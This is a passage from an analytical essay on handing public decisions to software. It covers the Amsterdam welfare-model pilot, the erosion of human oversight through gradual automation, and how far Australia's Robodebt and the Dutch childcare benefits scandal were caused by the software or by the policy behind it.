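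Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city, drew the opposite lesson. He thought the city had used every tool for responsible AI and still pursued a fundamentally bad idea, because it was judging people by data about past behaviour. He suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory too, but the group didn't see human bias as a reason to try a machine.

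The pilot is good evidence that machines can make bias measurable, including human bias, but weaker evidence that measuring it leads anyone to act. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

### Access, and a reason to look

The tests in Amsterdam found only the differences that somebody looked for. The city hadn't checked whether the model treated parents differently, but Lighthouse Reports did and found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged. Even a long list of groups to test could omit combinations such as migrant women in one neighbourhood, and a model's results can't be compared across groups that nobody records.

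Outsiders also need access. Amsterdam released its documents and code almost immediately, but Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back only the totals. The journalists had to trust those figures, and the city couldn't reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

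Other authorities could have checked their models in the same way but didn't. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Both had the records that defenders of delegation value. Amsterdam had a stronger reason to use such records, because earlier Dutch scandals had made its officials afraid of causing another.

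### Who should bear the weight of a grave decision

Some people would object even to a perfectly audited machine on grounds of dignity. They think a person should bear the moral weight of a grave decision, such as jailing someone, even if a machine would decide more accurately. In their view, the defendant is owed the attention of someone who can understand what jail would mean to him and who has to live with having sent him there. Weizenbaum objected to computer judges for similar reasons.

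The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research suggesting that many benefit recipients share this unease. Offering them a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and didn't overcome their basic rejection of its use in welfare decisions. But they may have expected the machine to make more mistakes, which is a different objection.

The bail study's highest estimate, that 420 of every 1,000 people jailed needn't have been, counts against the dignity argument. A man who loses his job and flat while in jail awaiting trial gains little from knowing that the judge thought hard about him. If a machine would prevent that much suffering, anyone who insists on a human judge has to explain why other people should spend months in a cell for that principle.

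One reply is that jailing fewer people overall doesn't settle what each person is owed. The machine would also jail some people whom a judge would have released, and the lower total doesn't explain why they are in jail. But a judge's mistakes also leave people in jail without a good explanation, possibly more people than the machine's would. This reply is therefore strongest where the machine's advantage is small or uncertain, as the Wisconsin trial suggests it can be.

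The argument also assumes that people feel the weight of their decisions and decide better because of it. But a recruiter who spends six seconds on a CV gives it little attention. Fear of blame can also make people harsher, since a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, while one who jails a harmless man probably won't. Albright (2024) found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions rose by 50% in marginal cases, perhaps because the recommendation protected judges' reputations. Officials can use such protection to avoid responsibility for harm, but it may also make timid ones more merciful.

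An office can respect the dignity argument without giving every decision back to people. The benefits office closes 60 applications a month for lack of a reply, which is 12 for each of its original five caseworkers. It could require a caseworker to call and speak to each of these applicants, including the one at the hostel, before closing the file, and leave the rest to the software.

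## Whether moving in small steps makes harm harder to notice

Over four changes, the benefits office went from five caseworkers who met every applicant to none. Its managers would probably have refused if someone had proposed this at the outset, but each time they only had to compare the new arrangement with the existing one.

The claim that small steps hide harm assumes that people compare each step with the one before it and never with the starting point, so they accept a total change they would have rejected as a single move.

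### Ten cuts of 15%

Suppose caseworkers spend 30 minutes on each file, and the supplier then updates the software ten times. After each update, the software summarises a little more of the file, and the manager cuts the review time by 15%.

| Updates so far | Minutes per file | Cut since the last update | Cut since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 25.5 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 15% | 39% |
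| 5 | 13.3 | 15% | 56% |
| 7 | 9.6 | 15% | 68% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 15% | 80% |

A manager who would refuse any cut above 20% would approve all ten cuts. Measured in minutes, the cuts shrink from four and a half at the first update to about one at the last.

Harm may not grow evenly with each cut to reading time. If a caseworker needs 12 minutes to read a file with its letters attached, the first five cuts may harm applicants very little. The sixth, from 13.3 minutes to 11.3, makes her start skipping letters, but the manager has no reason to examine it more closely than the fifth.

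Staff turnover makes it easier to lose track of the starting point. Someone who joins after the seventh update learns that a file takes under ten minutes, and any later cut looks small to her too. A commentary in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, describes something similar in companies that use AI, where each gain in productivity "becomes the new baseline" and deadlines tighten to match.

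This arithmetic shows that small cuts can add up to a large one, but it doesn't show that people overlook the total. The manager could find the original figure in an old staffing plan, and a caseworker who was there from the start remembers spending half an hour on a file. They may know the total and think it reasonable. The claim that small steps make harm harder to notice therefore needs evidence that people who go through the steps object less than people who face the same change all at once.

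### Pennies in a jar

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four experiments designed to make this comparison. In the first, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected estimates of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so high estimates paid better. But the computer checked 10% of the time and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate outside that range.

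The jar always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to about $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and passed the 10% limit in the fourth. From the eleventh round on, everyone saw the same estimates of about $14. Participants who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of these estimates, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump.

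In the second experiment, participants completed 12 such rounds and then estimated the money in the jar themselves, earning more if they were accurate. The slow-rise group guessed $11.14 on average, and the other group guessed $10.23. This suggested that the slow rise had shifted people's own idea of how much the jar held, though not nearly to $14.

These results can't be relied on. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies, which hadn't confirmed the original findings, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman reported that he had never had the raw data.

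A failed replication doesn't prove that small steps make no difference, since the effect may be smaller than first reported or may appear only in some settings. But this one is relevant to oversight because the participants were checking other people's work, while most other experiments on slippery slopes are about people's own dishonesty.

Experiments on this question conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one by Welsh and colleagues, in which 73 students solved maths problems for money. One group could earn $2.50 per correct answer from the start, another earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and a third started at 25 cents and could earn more each round. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*, people made more unethical choices when temptation grew gradually than when they abruptly faced a large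 one, and putting them in a vigilant frame of mind reduced the effect. Welsh and colleagues' paper, *The Slippery Slope* (2015), attributes this effect to moral disengagement, the process of excusing oneself that Bandura described.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance straight away than when they had first committed minor forms of it. This may be because people have to justify a single large wrong to themselves only once.

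Neither result applies easily to the benefits office. Someone who cheats or takes a bribe usually knows what she is doing, even if she came to it gradually, whereas the worry about the manager is that she doesn't notice the change at all. Research on vision by Simons, which Gino and Bazerman cite, is closer to her situation, because it found that people often miss gradual changes in what they are looking at. But the manager can check old reports, while someone looking at a picture can compare it only with her memory.

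### Relying more and checking less

Research on people who use AI gives more evidence about how reliance grows, although it doesn't compare gradual and sudden introduction. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own work on different kinds of AI assistance. He found that people came to rely more over time on systems designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers instead of helping them think. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors.

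This fits the small-steps claim, because vigilance declines while nothing appears to be going wrong. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that anyone who uses a reliable tool for long enough may stop checking it, even if they got the whole tool on the first day. Spatola also blames working conditions. When staff are short of time and have targets to meet, the drawbacks of questioning the system can outweigh the apparent benefits.

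Le and Kunz offer another explanation, based on six experiments with 1,370 participants. They studied what they call AI complacency, in which employees intentionally neglect to check AI output even when it contains systematic errors, and they attribute it mainly to a lack of accountability for monitoring. If they are right, an office that automated in ten steps would have the same problem as one that automated overnight, as long as neither made anyone responsible for checking.

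Checking less can also be sensible. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI makes fewer errors. If software is wrong about one file in ten, a caseworker who spends five minutes checking each file finds an error about every 50 minutes. If it is wrong about one in 100, finding an error takes her more than eight hours. She may then decide to check less, knowing exactly how much she used to check. Whether that is wise depends on how a missed error would affect the applicant.

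Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' checking of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, changes with experience. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to have all actions approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions chose this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

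Experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the program starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience, with new users checking each action beforehand and so seldom needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the program run and step in when it goes wrong.

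The interruptions are weaker evidence that users are watching carefully than they seem. In a large sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% occurred because the program was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rate per turn can also rise because each turn contains more work. If turns grew from 10 actions to 30, a rise from 5 to 9 interruptions per 100 turns would mean a fall from one per 200 actions to one per 333. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from Anthropic's figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

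The figures don't show that individual users drifted gradually, although Anthropic thinks the smooth rise in automatic approval reflects a steady build-up of trust. A user can turn on automatic approval in one step, and if people did this at different times, the average would rise smoothly even though each of them changed abruptly. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the program more from the beginning than those who gave up after 20. To detect drift, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time and see whether they gradually approved a wider range of actions.

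Some people notice that they are relying more on a machine and continue anyway. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* describes a three-month study of chess clubs. Students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who got only controlled, automatic help. INSEAD Knowledge's *How demand AI assistance undermines learning* reports that the students with unlimited help knew they relied on it too much, yet used it more and more.

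### When the starting point moves too

An office could make the ten cuts easier to notice by printing the original 30 minutes at the top of every monthly report. That works for a number, but what people used to consider a fair decision is harder to record.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe a loop that could change this standard. As people follow advice from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, their decisions gradually shape what everyone regards as normal. Developers then train new models on records of those decisions. They can filter out machine-written text or save data from before such models existed, but earlier models would still influence people's present behaviour. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno therefore question whether a human baseline free of AI still exists.

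This kind of loop could make the benefits office's software look more accurate even if the software never changed. Suppose it proposes closing all 60 late applications each month, and the caseworkers at first keep 12 of them open. An auditor who judges the software by the caseworkers' decisions would report that it is right about 80% of late applications. After two years of reading its proposals, the caseworkers keep only three open, and the auditor would report 95%. If the office then bought a new program trained on recent decisions, that program would learn to close nearly every late application.

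Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that the evidence for the whole loop is thin. Most studies of people who consult AI about health, law or money measure intentions or self-reported use, not whether people acted on the advice without checking it. Researchers have found that vocabulary typical of language models is spreading into academic writing and podcasts. Controlled studies have found that AI can improve each person's work while making different people's work more alike. No one has yet studied what happens when this more uniform work becomes training data.

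A change in the standard may also be an improvement. The Dutch officials' practice of giving girls smaller grants because they could sew was once the human baseline, and few people would want to return to it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that delegation can improve decisions, and that any judgment of it depends on the baseline and on whose outcomes one counts.

The standard can move even while every individual stays the same, if the mix of people changes. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this with two types of people. Conditional cooperators cooperate if they think the other side is likely enough to do the same, while selfish people cheat whenever they can. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. People meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both do well if they cooperate but each does better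 by cheating.

Each person first chooses an AI agent to act for her, and the other person can see which kind she chose. A "moral" agent can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or cheat. In the paper's example, two cooperators earn 3 each and two cheats earn 1 each. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which is worth another 3 to them but doesn't add to their earnings.

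Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. Without AI, they are too few to risk cooperating, so everyone cheats and earns 1. Once moral agents are available, 60% of the conditional cooperators choose one, because it lets other conditional cooperators trust them. But selfish people can now cheat these agents safely. Selfish people earn 1.8 on average, while conditional cooperators earn 1.16.

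Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings slowly becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls, and as it falls, fewer of them find a moral agent worth having. The decline stops when they make up a sixth of the population. By then nobody uses the moral agents and everyone cheats again. Without the moral agents, both types would have kept earning 1 and the share would have stayed at a third, so the technology has halved the proportion of people inclined to cooperate without changing anyone's preferences.

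The model uses no data, and its agents restrict their own users instead of deciding about other people, so it applies to the benefits office only by analogy. Suppose the office promotes whoever clears files fastest. Careful caseworkers might leave one by one without becoming less careful, and the pace of those who stayed would become normal. A survey asking each remaining caseworker whether her own standards had slipped would find no decline.

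The result also depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, the model allows an outcome in which both types use moral agents and turn away anyone who doesn't. Both types then earn the same, so the proportion of each type doesn't change. But the model also allows outcomes in which selfish people still do better.

### The case for small steps

Moving gradually also lets an organisation find out what a system does while there is still time to stop. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check after a limited pilot showed that its bias had reversed. If the city had handed over every application at once, the model would have wrongly flagged many more people before anyone found out, and the caseworkers might already have gone.

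How much a gradual handover helps depends on how people discover mistakes. Suppose a benefits office's software wrongly closes 3% of the files it handles. If the office gives the software all 1,000 files a month from the start, 30 are wrongly closed each month. If the office starts with 100 files and adds another 100 each month, three are wrongly closed in the first month, six in the second and nine in the third. An audit after three months would find 90 victims of the sudden change and 18 of the gradual one. But if every victim complains and the office investigates only after 30 complaints, it would discover the problem after one month of the sudden change or four months of the gradual one, and 30 people would have been harmed either way.

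Giving the software a growing share of the files also allows a comparison that the ten cuts do not. While the software handles a tenth of the files, caseworkers still handle the rest as they always have, so anyone can check its results against theirs. When the office cuts the time for every file by 15%, no files are left that get the old treatment. An organisation can therefore move slowly and still compare the new arrangement with the old one if it first tries the finished arrangement on a few cases, instead of changing all of them a little at a time.

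Sudden change doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. Dutch politicians debated the abrupt automation of speeding fines no more openly than the slow automation of student grants. Small steps are easy to reverse only while the organisation still employs people who can do the work, and the benefits office no longer employs any by its fifth stage.

### A direct comparison

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could find 60 offices that are about to adopt the same software and randomly assign 20 to get all of it on one day and another 20 to get it in ten monthly steps, ending with the same arrangement. They would then add invented files for which the software's proposal was clearly unjust, and count how many the staff caught.

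Staff in the gradual offices would have used parts of the software for months before the last step, so they might miss more errors because of long use rather than small steps. The researchers could allow for this by testing the sudden offices twice, once soon after the change and again after their staff had used the software for as long as staff in the gradual offices.

The last 20 offices would also take the ten steps, but would receive a monthly page comparing the current review time with the original. If small steps hide harm because people forget where they started, these offices should catch more of the unjust files than the other offices that changed gradually. The researchers should also ask the managers in all 60 offices how long it used to take to review a file and whether they would choose the present arrangement if they were starting over. A manager who gives the right figure and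 would choose the present arrangement has noticed the change and accepted it.

An office can set a fixed limit before it has the results. If the benefits office had promised at the start to reconsider the whole arrangement before letting review time fall below 15 minutes, the manager would have had to stop at the fifth cut.

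## Whether the machine or the policy was to blame in two benefit scandals

The Australian and Dutch governments each handed parts of their benefit systems to software and harmed so many people that both countries held national inquiries. Australia's scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used an unlawful and often wrong calculation to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people. In the Netherlands, the tax administration made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often because of small mistakes.

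Some blame automation for the harm because it removed the people and checks that would have stopped it. Others blame unlawful or cruel policies, pointing out that the tools were simple, that people gave warnings, and that Dutch officials enforced the rules themselves. A government that blames automation would bring back caseworkers, but this would do little good if they had to apply the same rules.

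### What Australian officials stopped checking

Australia reduces unemployment and similar benefits according to what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments, had for years compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), by barnoldlaw, reprints the overview in which a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, described this process. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to give more exact pay details. DHS could claim a debt only after these steps.

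In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier financial years. Pursuing them at 20,000 a year would have taken 43 years. DHS began with pilots and a manual version, in which staff ran the process but no longer needed confirmation from an employer. If someone didn't respond, DHS could claim a debt based on the tax office's figure alone.

A limited release of an online system followed in July 2016, and the last part of that release involved around 1,000 people. In September DHS opened the system fully and began sending 20,000 letters a week. Software now calculated the debts, and DHS wanted to process most cases without staff. Those who set up the system left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes a November 2016 press release in which the minister,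 Alan Tudge, celebrated the jump from 20,000 interventions a year to 20,000 a week.

| Stage | What staff did | What they stopped checking |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Investigated about 20,000 files a year | – |
| Pilots and manual version, 2015 | Ran the process by hand | Whether the employer confirmed when the person had worked |
| Online system, from 2016 | Directed people to the website | Whether the person had received the letter, and whether earlier evidence contradicted the debt |
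| Later versions, 2017–2019 | Answered many more enquiries and made some manual checks | Whether income had been steady, when nobody supplied payslips |

The third row resembles the hostel resident's case. DHS wrote to former recipients at the last address it held, although some had stopped claiming benefits years earlier and moved. It treated their silence as a reason to demand repayment, and some first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

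After heavy criticism in the press, DHS paused the online system in January 2017 and revised it. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, lists two later versions. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to take on many temporary staff to handle enquiries. The system still used the same calculation until 19 November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer base debts on that calculation alone.

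### How averaging turned honest claims into debts

The calculation is called income averaging. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assumes she earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was out of work.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight for someone with no income and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. The woman claims only while she is out of work and declares her income truthfully.

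| Each fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Income she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income the software assumed | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | – | $100 |
| Apparent overpayment | – | $500 |

She owes nothing, but she appears to owe 13 times $500, or $6,500. DHS could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to $7,150.

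Her total for the year is correct, so an official who rechecked it against the tax records would find no mistake, but one who phoned her and asked when she had stopped work would find the error immediately. Averaging is accurate only if someone earned the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Australian law used actual fortnightly income so that people would get help in the fortnights when they needed it.

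Under the old process, DHS had to establish the debt, but under Robodebt the woman had to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier. When the scheme began, DHS's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business, and some people were embarrassed to tell an employer they had been on benefits. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

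A clerk with a calculator who followed the same instructions would have reached the same wrong figure. But some errors came from the software itself, which sometimes deleted income that people had declared and could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name in two sets of records. DHS had not tested the screens on users before the launch.

### What Australian officials knew

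In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and policy staff warned that it might produce wrong debts. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, also had reservations about proposing the scheme without testing.

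In February 2015, DHS told the ministers concerned that the scheme would need a change in the law. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the submission. Officials had left a crucial fact out of the document Cabinet approved before the software had processed any cases.

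The 2015 pilots were another warning, because only about 40% of people made contact and DHS could therefore expect to use averaging on most of the rest. The Royal Commission considered that 60% of the planned cases would end in probably inaccurate debts as a result, according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. That would be about 520,000 of the original 866,857. DHS launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots. Starting small had given DHS the information it needed, but nobody with the power to stop the system acted on that information.

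Staff also saw what was wrong. In January 2017 the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, told them by email that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income or calculated debts. Colleen Taylor, a long-serving front-line officer, replied that Campbell was being misled, according to the Canberra Times. The same month, another long-serving employee told a journalist that officers weren't allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already provided. Within 15 minutes of learning this, Tudge had dictated a response for the journalist that didn't address the wrong debts.

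Other staff later told the Royal Commission anonymously that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023). By then the scheme's outcome was known, so Taylor's email is better evidence of what staff recognised at the time.

Her email seems to conflict with the idea that people who stop making decisions soon lose the ability to recognise a wrong. But she knew how DHS had worked when officers still investigated, and the full online system was only four months old. Someone who had joined later and never seen an investigation might have believed Campbell.

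The view that institutions lose their objectors only partly fits DHS. Its leaders judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much it saved, much as the benefits manager relies on her monthly page. However, DHS still had objectors. The people who wrote the minister's briefings during 2016 left the objections out.

### Rulings that changed nothing

Anyone DHS pursued could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that the way DHS used averaging was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times. Other members reached similar conclusions.

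Carney later said that the government had "gamed" the tribunal. In his account for the University of Sydney (2023), it lost 220 cases at the tribunal's first level and appealed none of them. The first level heard cases in private and didn't publish its decisions, while an appeal would have made the reasoning public. Carney was one of the scheme's best-known critics, but the Royal Commission's findings support him on the main point, that DHS did what the tribunal ordered in each case while continuing to use averaging on everyone else.

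Some officials may not have known what the tribunal had decided. The New Daily (2023) reports that the manager of DHS's appeals branch hadn't read a key 2017 ruling, and that she told the Royal Commission nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The benefits office had the same difficulty with appeals, which arrive one at a time. But if a ruling finds that averaging can't prove a debt, it applies to every debt based on averaging, so DHS needed to read only one such ruling carefully.

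The Royal Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after DHS claimed debts from them. Individual deaths may have prompted internal reviews, but neither DHS nor DSS then examined the scheme as a whole.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have done so in early 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a DSS official, intentionally misled his office during its investigation. In April he reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and for the next two years ministers cited his report in answer to critics.

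Some of the officials' conduct fits the view that overseers avoid knowledge they would have to act on. In August 2018, outside solicitors sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and DSS never had it finalised. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers prepared a critical report, which the government never formally received. The Royal Commission found that DHS's chief counsel gave executives no advice about the legal risk because she knew they didn't want it, although the National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that her conduct wasn't corrupt. Officials could have done all of this without computers, so it doesn't show that delegating to software made the truth easier to avoid.

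The public had known what was wrong since the end of 2016. That December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to Tudge that averaging produced inaccurate debts. The New Daily (2024) reports that the public service commissioner found Campbell had caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts were potentially inaccurate. The full online system had run for about three months before the press exposed it, but the government continued to use averaging for nearly three years afterwards. Delegation might explain why ministers failed to notice the harm in those first three months, but it can't explain why averaging continued after the problem was public.

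### Dutch parents and the all-or-nothing rule

The Netherlands helps parents pay for childcare through an income-dependent benefit. Parents receive advances based on estimates and must repay anything they weren't entitled to after the year ends. The tax administration, which ran the scheme, used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and staff checked those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of Dutch nationality as an indicator was discriminatory. Fraud teams also investigated childcare agencies and treated all the parents who used them as suspects.

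A parent under suspicion had to prove what she had paid. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000 and she must pay the other €2,000, but she can document only €1,500 of that. The missing €500 is about 4% of the total cost, so a proportionate rule would take back about 4% of the benefit, or €417. The tax administration held that a parent who hadn't paid her full share had no right to any benefit for that year, so it would have demanded the whole €10,000 back.

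About 69,000 people have applied for redress, and the Dutch government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims (Rijksoverheid, *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*, 2026).

In *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives examined how this had happened. It found that the law had made parents responsible for the accuracy of complicated information and had stopped distinguishing mistakes from fraud, so those who most needed help suffered most.

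The inquiry blamed all three branches of government. Cabinets cut the budgets of the agencies that paid benefits, believing this would have no bad consequences, and left the agencies to decide where to save. They also justified fraud checks by the money the checks would bring in, which gave officials a reason to look for fraud where there was none. Members of parliament passed poor laws, failed to fix them and, together with journalists, pressed for tougher action against fraud. The administrative courts knew the policies had devastating results but failed to protect people. The highest court for these cases accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

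The committee calls all of them "blind", but a judge who knows what her ruling will do to a family isn't short of information. Members of parliament may have lacked information, since few would have seen a parent's file. Yet the committee says the legislature was unwilling to solve the problems, which suggests it knew about at least some of them.

Officials gave warnings here too. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, wrote in an internal memo that the agency had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow her advice. She is now the junior minister responsible for redress.

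### Removing the software or the rule

One way to divide the blame is to ask what would have happened if each government had removed either the software or the policy. Australia's history gives a rough answer. Before 2015, DHS used software to compare records, but staff had to investigate before claiming a debt, and the Royal Commission found nothing comparable to Robodebt in that period. The 2015 version kept staff in the process but let DHS claim debts without confirmation, and it already produced debts that were probably wrong. Averaging was therefore enough to cause the error, and the online system spread it to many more people.

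Software greatly increased the number of victims. The government eventually refunded about 381,000 people. Nobody knows how many cases DHS could have processed by hand, because averaging takes much less time than an investigation, but processing 20,000 a week would have required a huge staff.

The best argument for blaming the machine is that the policy may not have existed without it. DHS expected the measure to save $1.1 billion on the original cases, and these savings depended on keeping staff out of most of them. If an officer had needed to work on each file, the scheme might have looked too expensive to propose.

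For a hypothetical comparison in the Dutch case, suppose there are 10,000 parents, 2,000 of them without Dutch nationality, and officials can check 1,000 parents. Among both Dutch and non-Dutch parents, 30% have a small gap in their paperwork.

| | Non-Dutch parents caught | Dutch parents caught | Total repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks, all-or-nothing rule | 60 | 240 | €3 million |
| Risk model, all-or-nothing rule | 150 | 150 | €3 million |
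| Risk model, proportionate rule | 150 | 150 | €125,000 |

In this example, the risk model largely determines which families suffer, and the repayment rule determines how much. The model makes non-Dutch parents four times as likely to face a check, so officials would check 500 Dutch and 500 non-Dutch parents. The number of non-Dutch parents caught would rise from 60 to 150, even though they were no less careful than Dutch parents. Removing the model would end that discrimination but leave 300 families owing €10,000 each. Keeping the model but adopting a proportionate repayment rule would reduce each demand to €417, but the checks would still discriminate.

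This comparison assumes that officials would carry out 1,000 checks either way. If software let them check more people, it would increase the number of victims as well. A risk score may also influence the official who reads the file, since a missing receipt can look like evidence of fraud when the file carries a warning.

Policy explains more of both scandals than the machine does. In each country the damage depended on a rule that people had chosen, and the damage continued after officials, courts or journalists had shown the rule's effects. Dutch officials were involved throughout. Australia brought back large numbers of staff after 2017 but kept claiming wrong debts, because the staff had to use the same calculation. This is a problem for any law that relies on human review as a safeguard.

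The automation reading still explains an important part of the Australian case. DHS decided to treat a tax record as proof, and in hundreds of thousands of cases this removed the kind of conversation that would have cleared the woman in the example. When an agency automates, such decisions pass from caseworkers to the system's designers.

### Redress and reform by late 2026

Australia's government refunded A$746 million and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts after a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, this would bring total repayment and compensation to A$2.4 billion.

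Holding individuals to account has been harder. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four of corruption, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to its investigators aren't admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence wasn't strong enough.

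The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, some of them about automation. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and it wanted agencies to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Several other recommendations would have helped even if DHS had used no software. The commission recommended that managers consult front-line staff and respond to what they report, that senior officials spend time serving the public, and that the tribunal publish important first-level rulings on benefits.

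The Australian Government counts 56 recommendations and accepted all of them, fully or in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out those on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The framework for automated decisions has taken longer. In March 2026, Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, was still calling for legislation requiring transparency, safeguards and oversight.

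In the Netherlands, every recognised parent had received a full assessment by February 2026 and was entitled to at least €30,000. About 7,400 had lodged objections. Parents who had lost a home or a job could claim more. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), about 19,000 had claimed by March, and 3,300 of them had received compensation. About 9,000 others were waiting for a committee that would have needed 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a faster route.

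Victims of the Dutch benefits scandal can apply for compensation through an online portal or tell their story to a foundation called Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that four out of five choose the foundation, even though it takes about three months and the portal can produce an offer within one. They may well want someone to listen to them, although some may simply expect a better offer. Their preference has created another backlog. The foundation completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the government sent parliament a bill in October 2026 that sets out the steps, deadlines and support more clearly.

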